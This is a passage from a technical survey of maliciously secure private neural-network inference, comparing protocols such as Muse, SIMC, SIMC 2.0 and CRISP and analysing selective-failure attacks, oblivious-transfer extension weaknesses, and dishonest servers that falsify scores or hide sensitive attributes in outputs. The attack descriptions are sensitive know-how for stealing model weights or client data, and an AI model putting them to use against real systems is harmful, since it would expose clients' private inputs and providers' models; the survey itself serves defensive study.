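*Circa* (2021), which speeds up the ReLUs in Delphi, identifies garbled-circuit evaluation as the slowest part of Delphi's online phase. Muse leaves that part nearly unchanged, which helps explain why its online phase is only moderately slower than Delphi's. Most of the overhead Muse adds is in preprocessing.

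| What was measured | Baseline | Muse's result |
|---|---|---|
| Online time | Equivalent semi-honest protocol | 1.7 to 2.2 times slower |
| Online traffic | Equivalent semi-honest protocol | 1.4 times as much |
| Preprocessing time | Delphi | About 2.2 times as long |
| Preprocessing traffic | Delphi | About 20 times as much |
| Preprocessing time | Overdrive | About 21 times faster |
| Online time | Overdrive | About 8.6 times faster |
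| Overall time | Earlier malicious protocols | 13.4 to 21 times faster |
| Overall traffic | Earlier malicious protocols | 2 to 3.6 times less |

The separate preprocessing figures and both comparisons with Overdrive come from the talk by Lehmkuhl and colleagues, and concern one small convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The rest come from the paper's abstract. The sources differ on the bandwidth saving over existing alternatives, which is 4.6-fold in the talk and 3.6-fold in the abstract. The slide with the figure of 20 omits its baseline, but it must be Delphi, because Muse uses less traffic than Overdrive.

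Muse's 21-fold speedup over Overdrive comes partly from its weaker guarantee. Overdrive is a general-purpose protocol that, unlike Muse, also protects against a dishonest server. The weaker guarantee may be a reasonable trade for a company that wants to protect its model from its customers.

Later papers make Muse's overhead sound much larger. Xu and colleagues say it needs at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi, and Fang and colleagues say approximately 15 times. For communication, this is consistent with the talk. *CryptoNite* reported 5.3 gigabytes for Delphi's garbled circuits, and the Delphi talk gave about 350 megabytes of online traffic for ResNet-32. If the garbled circuits grow 20-fold and the online traffic 1.4-fold, the total rises from 5.65 to about 106 gigabytes, or roughly 19 times. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines measurements from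 different papers.

In the talk, both phases took about 2.2 times as long as Delphi's, so the later factor of 15 probably refers to traffic rather than computation. More traffic can still cause delays on an ordinary internet connection. At 100 megabits per second, sending 5.3 gigabytes takes about seven minutes, and sending 106 gigabytes takes almost two and a half hours. A service could transfer this data overnight for a few predictions, but hardly for thousands.

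The measurements come from a prototype. Lehmkuhl and colleagues warn that the code has not been carefully reviewed, lacks complete versions of several components needed for full security, and should not be used in production. They say the missing parts don't affect the benchmarks. The main version of the code measures the preprocessing steps separately, and the end-to-end version still had known bugs. The benchmark results may well be right, but the released software doesn't provide the security that the protocol is designed to provide.

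Xu and colleagues attribute almost 99% of Muse's communication to the non-linear layers, the ReLUs, and give a formula for the traffic per ReLU. With a 44-bit prime and 128-bit labels, the part of the formula that doesn't depend on the circuit's size is about 190 kilobytes. A garbled ReLU circuit with 249 AND gates, the number Xu and colleagues count for SIMC, takes about 8 kilobytes. Making sure that the client gets the right labels therefore requires far more communication than the circuit those labels are for. Chandran and colleagues concentrated on this step, and a version of their protocol is as efficient as Muse in the online phase and much more efficient in preprocessing.

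## Cheaper protection against clients after MUSE

SIMC, a protocol by Chandran and colleagues, removes Muse's resource-intensive check on which labels the client takes. It lets the client take any labels, and the server checks whether they were the right ones before releasing the scores. Two later protocols, SIMC 2.0 and CRISP, keep SIMC's check and make the rest of the computation more efficient.

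### How SIMC computes a ReLU

As in Muse, the server has a secret key a. After each linear layer, the two parties hold additive shares of the hidden output y and of its tag, a·y.

The server garbles a circuit for the ReLU, and the client gets the labels for its share of y by oblivious transfer. The client doesn't have to prove anything about its choice. The circuit adds the two shares and outputs all the bits of y and ReLU(y). Neither party decodes the output in SIMC, whereas the server does in Delphi. The client gets one label for each output bit and can't tell whether each label stands for 0 or 1.

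The server made these labels, so it can also use them as one-time pads, random strings that hide a message completely as long as nobody uses them twice. For each bit of ReLU(y), it draws two random numbers and prepares two messages. If the key is 7 and the random numbers are 50 and 30, the messages are

(50, 30) for a bit of 0, and (50 + 1, 30 + 7) = (51, 37) for a bit of 1.

The server encrypts the first message with the wire's 0-label and the second with its 1-label, and sends both. The client can tell which of the two it can decrypt from the first bit of its label, which the server assigned at random.

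If the bit is 1, the client gets 51 and 37, and the server keeps −50 and −30. Their shares add up to 1 and 7, which are the bit and its tag. If the bit is 0, the client gets 50 and 30, and both sums are 0. In both cases the client sees only random-looking numbers.

Each party then multiplies its shares of each bit by the bit's place value (1, 2, 4 and so on) and adds up the results on its own. This gives the parties shares of ReLU(y) and its tag for the next linear layer. They do the same with the bits of y, but only to get shares of y's tag.

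Muse needs millions of multiplication triples because it multiplies hidden bits by secret numbers. SIMC avoids the triples because a bit times the key is either 0 or the key, so the client only has to decrypt one of two ciphertexts.

### Catching a false input

The parties now have two versions of the tag of y, one from the linear layer and one rebuilt from the number that went into the circuit. If the client used its true share, the two are equal.

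In the running example, the client's share of y is 4 and the server's is 17, so y is 21. With a key of 7, the tag from the linear layer is 147, or 46 modulo 101. If the client takes the labels for 34 instead of 4, the circuit works with 51, and the rebuilt tag is 357, or 54 modulo 101. To make the tags match, the client would have to subtract 8 from its share of the rebuilt tag, but it can't work out that number without the key.

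The client could also cheat when it encrypts its shares of ReLU(y) and the tag for the next linear layer. From these the server computes, under encryption,

a²·(a·x − t),

where x and t are the number and the tag that the shares add up to. The result is zero if t is the right tag for x.

The server saves all these differences until the end of the network. It multiplies each by a fresh random number, so that errors don't cancel, and adds them up. The client sends its share of the sum. If the sum is zero, the server releases its share of the scores. Otherwise it aborts. A client can still shift its shares in every layer, but it won't get the scores it needs for its equations.

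When a client has cheated, the sum is a polynomial of degree at most three in the key. Such a polynomial has at most three roots modulo a prime, so the cheating would go undetected for at most three values of the key. With a 44-bit prime, the client's chance of escaping detection is less than one in two trillion.

### Traffic per ReLU

Xu and colleagues give formulas for the number of bits that the two protocols send per ReLU:

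Muse: 2dL + 190kL + 232k²

SIMC: 2cL + 4kL + 6k²

Here L is the security parameter and also the length of a label, k is the length of a number in bits, and d and c are the numbers of AND gates in the protocols' circuits. Each AND gate takes 2L bits because modern garbling needs two ciphertexts per gate instead of the four in the textbook version.

With L = 128 and k = 44, the terms that don't involve AND gates come to about 1.52 million bits for Muse and 34,000 for SIMC. The 249 AND gates in SIMC's circuit add about 64,000 bits, bringing its total to 98,000 bits, or roughly 12 kilobytes.

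On Muse's benchmarks, two small classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, Chandran and colleagues measured 23 to 29 times less communication than Muse and a speedup of up to 11.4 times. The ReLU step alone required over 28 times less communication and ran up to 43 times faster. According to the paper's *Artifact Appendix*, the totals come from running each type of layer separately and adding the results.

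The measured saving is larger than the formulas predict. If Muse's circuit also had 249 AND gates, Muse would send about 1.58 million bits per ReLU, 16 times as much as SIMC. Muse's circuit would need almost 4,800 gates for Muse to send 28 times as much. Muse's software probably sends data that the formula leaves out.

Chandran and colleagues also say that SIMC outperforms the best semi-honest system. They presumably mean one that uses garbled circuits, such as Delphi. CrypTFlow2, which doesn't use garbled circuits, sends about 6,400 bits for a ReLU on a 44-bit number, by Fang and colleagues' formula. SIMC sends 15 times as much.

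### SIMC 2.0: smaller circuits and faster matrix products

About two thirds of SIMC's traffic per ReLU is now the garbled circuit itself, so Xu and colleagues made the circuit smaller. They use the fact that

ReLU(y) = y · sign(y),

where sign(y) is 1 if y is positive and 0 otherwise. The circuit outputs the bits of y and the sign, but no longer ReLU(y). The parties turn the sign into tagged shares with SIMC's one-time pads, then multiply it by y using a multiplication triple. The circuit needs 161 AND gates instead of 249, and the traffic per ReLU falls from 11.92 to 9.21 kilobytes, not counting the triples, which the parties make in advance.

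The circuit shrinks to about two thirds of its old size, not by about two thirds, as the paper's abstract says. The published protocol also treats the sign as a 44-bit number, although one bit is enough. Sending ciphertexts for that bit alone would save another 10% or so.

The bigger gain is in the linear layers. A ciphertext holds up to 4,096 numbers in separate slots, and one multiplication acts on all of them at once. But to add up the products, the server has to rotate the ciphertext, which moves the numbers to other slots so that they line up. Rotations are much slower than the other operations, and SIMC needs 12 of them for a row of 4,096 weights.

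SIMC 2.0 needs no rotations. The server has to split the result into shares anyway, so it masks the individual products before they are added, and each party then adds its own shares in plaintext. Suppose the parties work modulo 101, the weights are 2 and 3, and the encrypted inputs are 4 and 5. The products are 8 and 15. The server subtracts the random numbers 60 and 70 from the encrypted products. The client decrypts the results, 49 and 46, and adds them to get 95. The server adds 60 and 70 to get 29. The two sums, 95 and 29, add up to 23, which is 8 + 15.

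On a local network, this reduced the time for such a row from 14.4 to 1.6 milliseconds. The largest speedup was 17.4 times, for a convolution with 2,048 input channels, where the number of rotations fell from 61,140 to 480. A convolution with larger 5-by-5 windows ran only 1.7 times faster. Whole networks ran 1.3 to 4.4 times faster than with SIMC.

These tests include much deeper networks than Muse's benchmarks, up to ResNet-152, though they use small CIFAR-10 photographs. Each ResNet-152 prediction still requires 46 gigabytes of traffic, which would take about an hour to send at 100 megabits per second.

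### CRISP: replacing the garbled circuit

CRISP, by Fang and colleagues, replaces garbled circuits with function secret sharing, which splits a function f into two keys, one for each party. Neither key reveals f, but when both parties apply their keys to the same public number z, they get additive shares of f(z).

The value x must stay hidden, so the parties first mask it with a random number r that neither of them knows. Each sends the other the sum of its shares of x and r, and both learn z = x + r. The keys encode the function ReLU(z − r). If z is greater than r, x is positive, and the parties get shares of the coefficients 1 and −r, which they use to compute 1·z − r = x. Otherwise both coefficients are zero, and so is the result.

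CRISP works modulo a power of two. Modulo 128, with x = 21 and r = 50, the parties learn z = x + r = 71. This is greater than 50, so they get shares of 71 − 50 = 21. If x is −15, z is 35, which is less than 50, so they get shares of 0.

A second pair of keys produces the tag in the same way, with the coefficients a and −a·r. It uses the same z, so the tag requires no further communication. Each party sends one 32-bit number per ReLU, which makes 64 bits in the online phase, compared with SIMC's 98,000. (The paper gives the traffic for 2¹⁸ ReLUs as about 2 kilobytes, but at 64 bits each it is 2 megabytes.)

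The comparison gives the wrong result when x + r wraps around. With x = 21 and r = 120, z is 13, which is less than 120, so the parties get 0 instead of 21. In a 32-bit ring this is rare for small values. For a hidden value of one million, it happens about one time in 4,300. These errors may contribute to CRISP's drop in accuracy from 81.61% to 81.56% on CIFAR-10.

The parties also need a way to make the keys, because neither may know r. Fang and colleagues suggest a semi-trusted dealer, a trusted third party or a maliciously secure two-party protocol. The first two bring in a party that Muse and SIMC don't need, and the third adds work. The paper doesn't specify which option its measurements assume. It reports 78 megabytes of preprocessing traffic for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 4,063 for SIMC. The 78 megabytes come to only about 460 bytes per ReLU, so they probably include sending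 finished keys but not running a secure protocol to make them.

### Tags in the imaginary part

SIMC's linear layers compute two encrypted products, one for the numbers and one for the tags. CRISP combines them by using CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme whose slots hold complex numbers. Most applications leave the imaginary part empty. CRISP puts the hidden value x in the real part and its tag in the imaginary part, so that a multiplication by a weight w handles both:

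w·(x + a·x·i) = w·x + a·w·x·i.

For a fully connected layer, this reduced the running time by 25% to 67%, depending on the encryption parameters. It didn't reduce traffic, because both protocols send five ciphertexts.

The table compares each successor with SIMC. The SIMC 2.0 figures are for an internet connection of 963 megabits per second, and the CRISP figures are for the online phase on a local network.

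| Protocol | Network | Time with SIMC | Time with successor | Traffic with SIMC | Traffic with successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMC 2.0 | ResNet-18 | 118 s | 66 s | 4.27 GB | 3.04 GB |
| SIMC 2.0 | ResNet-152 | 1,780 s | 685 s | 64.25 GB | 46.28 GB |
| CRISP | 2-layer digit classifier | 8.3 s | 4.7 s | 174 MB | 49 MB |
| CRISP | 7-layer CIFAR-10 classifier | 34.5 s | 22.4 s | 2,244 MB | 136 MB |

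CRISP's headline figures, up to 94% less traffic and 43% less delay, come from the last two rows. On the CIFAR-10 network, nearly all the traffic saving comes from the ReLUs, but 95% of the time saving comes from the linear layers, because sending data on a local network takes little time. The traffic saving would matter more on a 100-megabit connection, because sending 2,244 megabytes takes three minutes there and sending 136 megabytes takes 11 seconds.

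Fang and colleagues did not measure CRISP against SIMC 2.0, which also speeds up the linear layers, so it is unclear which handles them faster.

CRISP's tags are also weaker than SIMC's in the setting the paper tested. Suppose a client adds 64 to a hidden value modulo 128, which makes a positive number negative. The tag then has to change by 64 times the key a, which is 0 if a is even and 64 if a is odd, so the client can guess the right change half the time. Fang and colleagues recognise this problem and adopt a known remedy, which adds s extra bits to every number and reduces the client's chance to 2⁻ˢ. But they ran all their experiments in a 32-bit ring, which has no room for the usual 40 extra bits. A version with that level of security would be slower.

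Another open point is that CKKS arithmetic is approximate, while the server's final check requires a sum of exactly zero. The server could round the errors away if they stayed small enough, but the paper doesn't work this out.

CRISP also omits one of the two checks in the method it builds on. The omitted check prevents selective failure attacks, in which a client learns a secret from whether the server aborts. Fang and colleagues argue that the final check catches false inputs anyway, but this doesn't fully answer the problem, since the abort itself reveals the secret.

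### The objection to SIMC

Fang and colleagues argue that SIMC can leak the inputs and outputs of its ReLU layers when a developer combines it with certain garbled-circuit optimisations. The main example is a reusable garbled circuit, which keeps the same labels for several inputs.

In SIMC, the client uses the first bit of an output label to choose which ciphertext to open. If the labels stay the same in every run, so does the mapping between this first bit and the hidden bit. A client that runs the circuit many times can then see when the hidden bit changes, and once it knows the bit's value in one run, it can work out the value in every other run. SIMC's circuit outputs the bits of both y and ReLU(y), so the client learns the ReLU's inputs and outputs and can then find the next layer's weights by linear regression.

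Reusing labels would also break SIMC more directly, because a client would collect both labels of an output wire over several runs. It could then decrypt both ciphertexts in the example above and subtract 30 from 37 to get the key, 7, which would let it forge any tag.

But SIMC doesn't reuse circuits. In Fang and colleagues' own description of the protocol, the server garbles a new circuit, with new labels, each time it runs the ReLU step. A footnote in their paper also limits the objection to cases where someone adds specific optimisations. Their experiment tested only the regression, which recovered the weights of a fully connected layer with a mean squared error below 0.0001. The regression started from known inputs and outputs, so the experiment doesn't show that SIMC would reveal those inputs and outputs.

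The objection therefore matters to developers who might swap in a different garbling scheme without checking the proof again. Some schemes would cause a simpler problem, because their labels lack the bit that the client uses to choose which ciphertext to decrypt. Neither problem affects SIMC as published.

### Transformers and third parties

No two-party protocol appears to provide client-malicious security for transformers yet. New designs still assume that the client follows the protocol. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), for example, requires both parties to do so.

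SIMC's one-time pads would work for any function that a garbled circuit can compute, including GELU and softmax. But softmax needs exponentials and a division, which take far more gates than a ReLU. Attention layers also multiply hidden values by each other, whereas SIMC's linear layers only multiply hidden values by weights that the server knows. The parties would need tagged multiplication triples to multiply two hidden values.

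Function secret sharing may be easier to extend, since its keys can carry the coefficients of other polynomials, such as those in BumbleBee's version of GELU. So far, Fang and colleagues have gone no further beyond ReLU than max-pooling, where CRISP reduced the traffic from 32 megabytes to 54 kilobytes. CRISP's tags might also interfere with other optimisations. *EncFormer*, for instance, already uses the imaginary part of its ciphertexts to pack more data.

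Existing protocols that protect transformers against malicious parties use more than two machines. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses three, and reports online performance on BERT and GPT-2 that matches or beats semi-honest protocols such as BOLT and BumbleBee. *SMASH*, a maliciously secure framework for language models, works with larger groups of machines.

A third machine also makes it more efficient to guard against the client alone. In *Don't Eject the Impostor*, Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues (2024) add a semi-honest helper server to the client and server used in Muse and SIMC. Their protocol, SOCIUM, sends 14 to 60 times less data than SIMC and needs no homomorphic encryption. They suggest that the service provider could run the helper itself, for example at a separate location. The client would then have to trust one company not to combine the data held by its two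 servers.

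## Learning secrets from an abort

Muse and SIMC protect the weights from a dishonest client, but they rely on the server to garble its circuits honestly. In a selective failure attack, a dishonest server builds a circuit that works for one value of a client's secret bit and breaks for the other. If the client aborts, the server learns the bit. A dishonest client can attack the server in a similar way through the oblivious transfers that deliver the wire labels.

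### One bad label

Oblivious transfer is supposed to hide from the server which wire label the client takes. Mohassel and Riva (2013), in *Garbled Circuits Checking Garbled Circuits*, describe how the server can find out anyway by offering a valid label for 1 and an invalid one for 0. The client can then evaluate the circuit if its bit is 1 but has to abort if its bit is 0, so the server learns the bit from whether the client aborts.

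Lindell and Pinkas note in *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation* that a client in this position can't complain without revealing its bit. Keeping quiet may not help either. In Delphi, the client has to return each ReLU's output before the next layer can start. If it returns the output labels or a hash of them, the server can see that the circuit failed. *Reuse It Or Lose It* (Mood, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) describes the leak as up to one bit, which the server learns from whether the outputs were correct.

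Suppose the parties work modulo 128, so that a share has seven bits and the top bit is the sign (64 to 127 stand for −64 to −1). The hidden value y is −12 and the server's share is 5, so the client's share is −17, which is represented as 111, or 1101111 in binary. The server has corrupted the label for a 0 in the client's top bit. That bit is 1, so the run succeeds, and the server learns that the client's share is negative.

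On its own, this says nothing about y, because the client's share is random. But the server knows that y is the client's share plus 5. If the hidden values in this layer lie between −20 and 20, y must be below 5. An abort would have meant that y was 5 or more. What the server learns depends on its own share:

| Server's share | Run succeeds (sign bit 1) | Client aborts (sign bit 0) |
|---|---|---|
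| 0 | y is negative | y is zero or positive |
| 5 | y is below 5 | y is 5 or more |
| 78 (−50) | y is 14 or more | y is 13 or less |
| 40 | Always | Never |

If the server's share is 40, the client's share is negative for every plausible y, so the server could have predicted the bit without cheating. The server learns something about the real value from a share bit only if the bit could still be 0 or 1, given the server's own share and what it knows about the layer.

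In a real protocol, the sign bit of a share is usually predictable. With 32-bit numbers and hidden values between minus one million and one million, both signs are possible for only about one in a thousand of the server's random shares. When the modulus is a power of two, the lowest bit is always informative because the lowest bits of the two shares determine the lowest bit of y, but the lowest bit of y is mostly rounding noise. The most useful target is a bit in between whose place value is about the size of the hidden values.

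### A corrupted gate

The server can avoid this guesswork by corrupting a gate inside the circuit. A ReLU circuit adds the two shares and checks the sign of the sum, so the true sign of y appears on one of its wires. The server picks a gate that takes this wire as an input. In textbook garbling, two of the gate's four ciphertexts can be decrypted only with the label for a negative sign, and the server replaces those two with random strings. The circuit then fails exactly when y is negative, whatever the shares are. All the labels from the oblivious transfer are valid, so checking them would not reveal the attack.

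In the first layer, y is a weighted sum of the client's input, and the server knows the weights. Each sign therefore gives the server one inequality that the input must satisfy.

### Several bits and several sessions

The server could corrupt labels on several wires at once, but it learns less per run. The bits of a random share behave much like independent coin flips, so a run with k corrupted labels has a 2⁻ᵏ probability of matching the server's guess on all k bits, and it succeeds only if they all match. For ten wires, that is one run in 1,024. A success reveals all ten bits, but a failure rules out only one of 1,024 combinations. On average, the server learns about 0.011 bits per run, compared with a full bit when it corrupts one label.

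Repeated sessions are a bigger problem. A client can't easily tell an attack from a software fault, so it may well retry after a failure. If it submits the same scan again, the masks are new but the hidden values are the same. The server can test a different sign each time, and after a hundred attempts it has a hundred inequalities about one scan. Even if the client stops after the first failure, a server that tests one random bit per session learns two bits on average, because half of its tests pass unnoticed.

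### Why client-malicious protocols leave this open

Nothing in Muse binds the server to valid labels, because its security proof assumes an honest garbler.

SIMC may even make the attack easier to hide. In the earlier example, its server encrypted the pair (50, 30) for a bit of 0 and (51, 37) for a bit of 1. For one of the bits of y, a dishonest server could send (51, 38) instead of (51, 37). The rebuilt tag would then be wrong, and the final check non-zero, exactly when the bit is 1. Only the server sees the result of that check. SIMC uses the bits of y only to rebuild the tag, so the scores would still be correct. The server could release them as usual, and the client would see no failure.

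This attack is inferred from SIMC's published steps rather than shown by experiment. The evidence for selective failure in private inference is generally weaker than the evidence for share shifting, which Lehmkuhl and colleagues evaluated on neural networks. In *Two-output Secure Computation With Malicious Adversaries*, shelat and Shen trace selective failure to two earlier papers on general two-party computation. We infer that it could be used against Delphi or SIMC because their servers garble circuits and their clients evaluate them.

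### Making many transfers from a few

In oblivious transfer, the client can instead attack a secret that belongs to the server. Delphi transfers 88 labels per ReLU, so a network with 30,000 ReLUs needs 2.64 million transfers per prediction. Oblivious transfer normally requires slow public-key cryptography, so protocols use oblivious transfer extension, which turns a small number of "seed" transfers into millions using only fast operations such as hashing. The classic method is IKNP, which Ishai and colleagues published in 2003.

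The server draws a secret string Δ, typically 128 bits long, and uses each bit as its choice in one seed transfer, with the client as the sender. For each seed transfer, the client prepares two columns of bits, with one row for each of the millions of final transfers. One column is random, and the other is the same column XORed with the client's choice bits, so the two columns differ wherever the client's choice is 1. The server receives one of the two columns, depending on the corresponding bit of Δ.

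Each row belongs to one final transfer. If the client's random row is t, the server's row q equals t when the client's choice is 0 and t ⊕ Δ when it is 1, where ⊕ is XOR. The server encrypts message 0 with a hash of q and message 1 with a hash of q ⊕ Δ. The client can decrypt the message it chose because the hash used for that message is always the hash of t, which the client can compute. To decrypt the other message, it would need the hash of t ⊕ Δ.

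An honest client uses the same choice bits in every column. Suppose Δ is 1011, t is 0110, and a dishonest client uses a choice of 1 in the third column and 0 in the others. The server's row is 0110 if the third bit of Δ is 0, and 0100 if it is 1. A client that already knows message 0 can hash both candidates and see which hash decrypts it. Here 0100 works, so the third bit is 1.

Patra, Sarkar and Suresh (2019), in *Fast Actively Secure OT Extension for Short Secrets*, worked out this attack for KK13, a relative of IKNP designed for short messages. The attack takes two hash computations per secret bit. They also found that it makes a protocol for comparing private lists vulnerable, but they did not apply it to private inference. In private inference, the messages are often random wire labels that the client doesn't know in advance, so the client would need another way to recognise the right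 one, such as running the circuit with each candidate and checking whether the output is valid.

### What the secret protects

A client that knows Δ can decrypt both messages in every transfer, so it gets both labels for each of its input wires. Many garbling schemes, including the one Mood and colleagues use, make the two labels of every wire in a circuit differ by the same secret string, so a client with both labels for one wire can work out both labels for all of them. It can then decrypt every gate, work out the server's share, read the hidden values and use them to solve for the weights.

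In SIMC, a client that obtained both labels of an output wire would also learn the server's key, which would remove the protection against share shifting. A client-malicious protocol that uses oblivious transfer therefore needs a version of oblivious transfer that is secure against a dishonest receiver.

### What the consistency checks enforce

Actively secure extension protocols add a check that the client used the same choice bits in every column. (In this literature, "active" means malicious.) The standard one is KOS, from Keller, Orsini and Scholl (2015), in *Actively Secure OT Extension with Optimal Overhead*. After the client has committed itself to its columns, the two parties draw a random coefficient for each row. The client sends two sums, one of its choices and one of its random rows, both weighted by these coefficients. The server computes the same weighted sum of its own rows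 and checks that

q = t + x·Δ,

where q, t and x are now the weighted sums. The parties also run a few hundred extra transfers or fewer with random choices and discard them, so that the sums don't reveal the client's real choices. Keller and colleagues report that all this takes at most 5% more time than the semi-honest protocol.

The check still lets a client test guesses about Δ. A client that deviates in one column can pass if it guesses one bit of Δ correctly, and otherwise the server aborts. This is another selective failure attack, this time against the server. Roy's *SoftSpokenOT* includes the leak in its security definition, which lets the client guess part of the secret and continues the protocol only if the guess is right.

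Such a leak can be harmless. A client that guesses k bits of Δ passes the check with probability 2⁻ᵏ and then has 128 − k bits left to guess, so its overall chance of finding Δ is still 2⁻¹²⁸. Nielsen, Nordholt and colleagues (2012), in *A New Approach to Practical Active-Secure Two-Party Computation*, measure leakage by how much it improves the attacker's overall chance of learning the whole secret. Their protocol needs 342 seed transfers instead of 128, by Patra and colleagues' count, to make up for what its own check leaks.

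The calculation assumes that the server draws a new Δ after every failed check. If it kept the old one, the client would learn one bit of Δ from each attempt, whether it passed or failed, and could learn all of Δ in 128 attempts.

### A flaw in a standard proof

In 2022, Roy showed that a key lemma in the KOS security proof was false. According to Diamond's *On the Security of KOS*, the proof overlooked that the client sees the random coefficients before it sends its sums, and so might choose sums that pass the check even though its rows are inconsistent. Roy found two attacks that, in some cases, make KOS less secure than its proof claimed, but still judged it secure enough in practice.

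Diamond later proved that the original protocol is secure if Δ is long enough. The proof requires a Δ of 5,122 bits to limit a powerful attacker's chance of success to 2⁻⁴⁰, so it doesn't cover the 128-bit version that people use. A 5,122-bit Δ is 40 times the usual length and would make the protocol barely practical.

The check that Patra and colleagues added to KK13 fared worse. It adds less than 0.03% to the traffic, but Roy found an attack on it that takes about 2³⁴ steps and succeeds one time in 256. A new system has little reason to use either check. Keller, Orsini and Scholl have since published a revised protocol, and SoftSpokenOT, which has its own proof of malicious security, ran almost five times as fast as IKNP on a one-gigabit connection.

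### Hiding each input bit among several

Lindell and Pinkas defend against a server that corrupts labels by replacing each of the client's input bits with s random bits whose XOR equals the original bit. The circuit first XORs them back together.

With s = 3, the client encodes a 1 as 100, 010, 001 or 111, and a 0 as 000, 011, 101 or 110. If the server corrupts the 0-label for one of the three bits, the client aborts half the time whether the real bit is 0 or 1, so the server learns nothing about it. To learn anything, the server has to corrupt the 0-labels for all three bits. The run then succeeds a quarter of the time if the real bit is 1, and never if it is 0. In general, these two success probabilities differ by 2⁻ˢ⁺¹, which is about one in 550 billion for s = 40.

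This multiplies the number of transfers by s. A better method lets the input bits share their random bits. Each input bit is the XOR of a different subset of them, chosen so that the server would have to guess at least 40 bits correctly to learn anything. *Fast Two-Party Secure Computation with Minimal Assumptions* (shelat and Shen, 2013) constructs such subsets from an error-correcting code. The table applies the published formulas to the network with 30,000 ReLUs, assuming 48 bytes per transfer.

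| Encoding | Transfers | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64 million | 127 MB |
| 40 random bits per input bit | 105.6 million | 5.1 GB |
| Shared random bits, earlier method | 10.56 million | 507 MB |
| Shared random bits, 2013 method | 2.64 million plus about 1,000 | 127 MB |

XOR gates add no traffic in modern garbling, but the client still has to compute them. If one encoding covered the whole network, each input bit might be the XOR of more than a million others. A practical system would encode smaller batches, where the 2013 method saves less.

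### Checking circuits and labels

XOR encoding doesn't protect against a corrupted gate. The usual remedy is cut-and-choose. The server garbles many copies of the circuit, and the client picks some at random for the server to open. If those are correct, the client evaluates the rest and takes the majority result. If an opened circuit is bad, the client can safely abort, because its random choice of circuits doesn't depend on its input.

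The client must not abort, however, when the evaluated circuits disagree. Lindell and Pinkas describe a server that garbles one bad copy, whose output is wrong only if the client's first input bit is 1. There is a fair chance that the client won't open that copy. Aborting over the disagreement would then reveal the bit, so the client has to accept the majority result even though it knows the server cheated.

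In their 2011 paper on two-output computation, shelat and Shen found that opening three fifths of the copies is close to optimal and gives a cheating probability of 2^(−0.32s) for s copies. Reaching 2⁻⁴⁰ takes 125 copies. *CryptoNite* measured 5.3 gigabytes for one set of Delphi's garbled circuits, so 125 copies would take about 660 gigabytes per prediction. Shelat and Shen's 2013 paper saves up to 60% by not sending the opened circuits in full, which would still leave about 265 gigabytes. The protocol that Huang, Katz and Evans present in *Efficient Secure Two-Party Computation Using Symmetric Cut-and-Choose* needs only about a third as many copies, but both parties have to garble them.

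Cut-and-choose can also cover the labels. The server commits to both labels for each wire in advance, so it can't change them later, and the client checks the label it receives against the commitment. This isn't enough, because a client that finds a mismatch and aborts still gives away its bit. To address this, shelat and Shen use a "committing" oblivious transfer. For the opened circuits, whose labels are no longer secret, the server reveals the random numbers it used in the transfers, which proves that it offered the right labels. This method needs no extra input bits or gates, but it works only with certain kinds of oblivious transfer.

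Delphi's client could check its labels against commitments during preprocessing, before it has an input. An abort would then reveal only a bit of a random number that the client throws away. But half the time the client would take the valid label, and the server would then know one bit of a number that the client later uses. Nielsen and colleagues handle a similar remaining leak by combining several random values into one, which stays secret unless all of them have leaked. For about a million gates, combining six at a time reduces the probability of a leak to 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

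Mohassel and Riva also discuss more efficient protocols that guarantee a correct output but let a cheater learn one bit through an abort. That leak may be acceptable for a single medical scan. A baby monitor that sends thousands of similar frames could leak a bit with each one, unless it stops using the service after the first abort.

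## What a dishonest server can do

A server that corrupts labels or gates learns about the client's input from whether the client aborts. Even when a run appears to finish normally, the server can return a false answer, design its model to expose the client's data or, if someone else owns the model, help a client steal the weights.

### False answers

*Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2023) considers a server that uses a low-quality model or returns random results, which could mislead a patient waiting for a diagnosis. In Delphi, the server can falsify an answer with a single addition to its share of the scores before sending it, just as a client can alter its own share. The server doesn't know the scores, but it can make one class win every time by adding a large enough number to that class's score.

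Under fully homomorphic encryption, the server can discard the client's input and encrypt any scores it chooses under the client's public key, which takes almost no computation. It can also run a smaller network than it promised, because the client never sees the layers. In Delphi, the client takes part in every layer, so it would notice a missing one, but it would not notice worse weights in a layer of the right size.

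Encryption doesn't help the client detect any of this. Secure messaging apps reject ciphertexts altered in transit, but homomorphic encryption can't, because the server computes by altering ciphertexts. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, point out that the client may not notice even a broken ciphertext. Too much noise garbles the message, but decryption still returns a number, and the client can't tell that it's wrong unless it knows what to expect.

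Malicious security doesn't guarantee a good answer, because the server can still supply any weights. Viand and colleagues give the example of a layer that computes w₁·x + w₂. A server that sets w₁ to zero carries out the agreed computation correctly, but the result is w₂ whatever the client sent.

The server can also treat clients differently. It doesn't see their inputs, but it usually knows whose account a request comes from, and in Delphi it could use different weights for each prediction. It might reserve the good model for customers who are likely to check, or cheat everyone occasionally. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of ordinary language-model services, treats occasional cheating as the hard case and notes that substituting a cheaper model on a small fraction of requests saves money while leaving most responses unchanged.

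### A second message in the scores

In Delphi only the client sees the scores, but clients may have to pass them on. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) mentions an insurance company that announced it was using videos of customers' faces to look for fraud. Even if customers computed their fraud scores privately, the company would want to see them, and whoever trained the model could have made it hide other information in them.

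The simplest way is to train two classifiers and mix their answers. Suppose one reports whether a person is smiling (1 or 0), the other reports some sensitive attribute (also 1 or 0), and the server's model returns

0.8 · smiling + 0.2 · sensitive attribute.

The result is 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. Rounding it gives the right answer about the smile, but the server can also tell 0 from 0.2 and 0.8 from 1.

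Malekzadeh and colleagues then trained single networks to do this less obviously. One of them recognised smiles in photographs of celebrities with 92.36% accuracy, slightly better than the 92.15% of a standard network. Its raw scores also revealed the person's sex with 97.21% accuracy, compared with 68.20% for the standard network's scores, which is about what one would get by always guessing the more common sex.

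A dishonest server can follow the protocol and still learn a second, unrelated attribute of the client's input by choosing a model that encodes the attribute in its scores. The server has to see those scores, because a yes-or-no label can't also encode an unrelated attribute unless the label is sometimes wrong.

### Learning from the client's reaction

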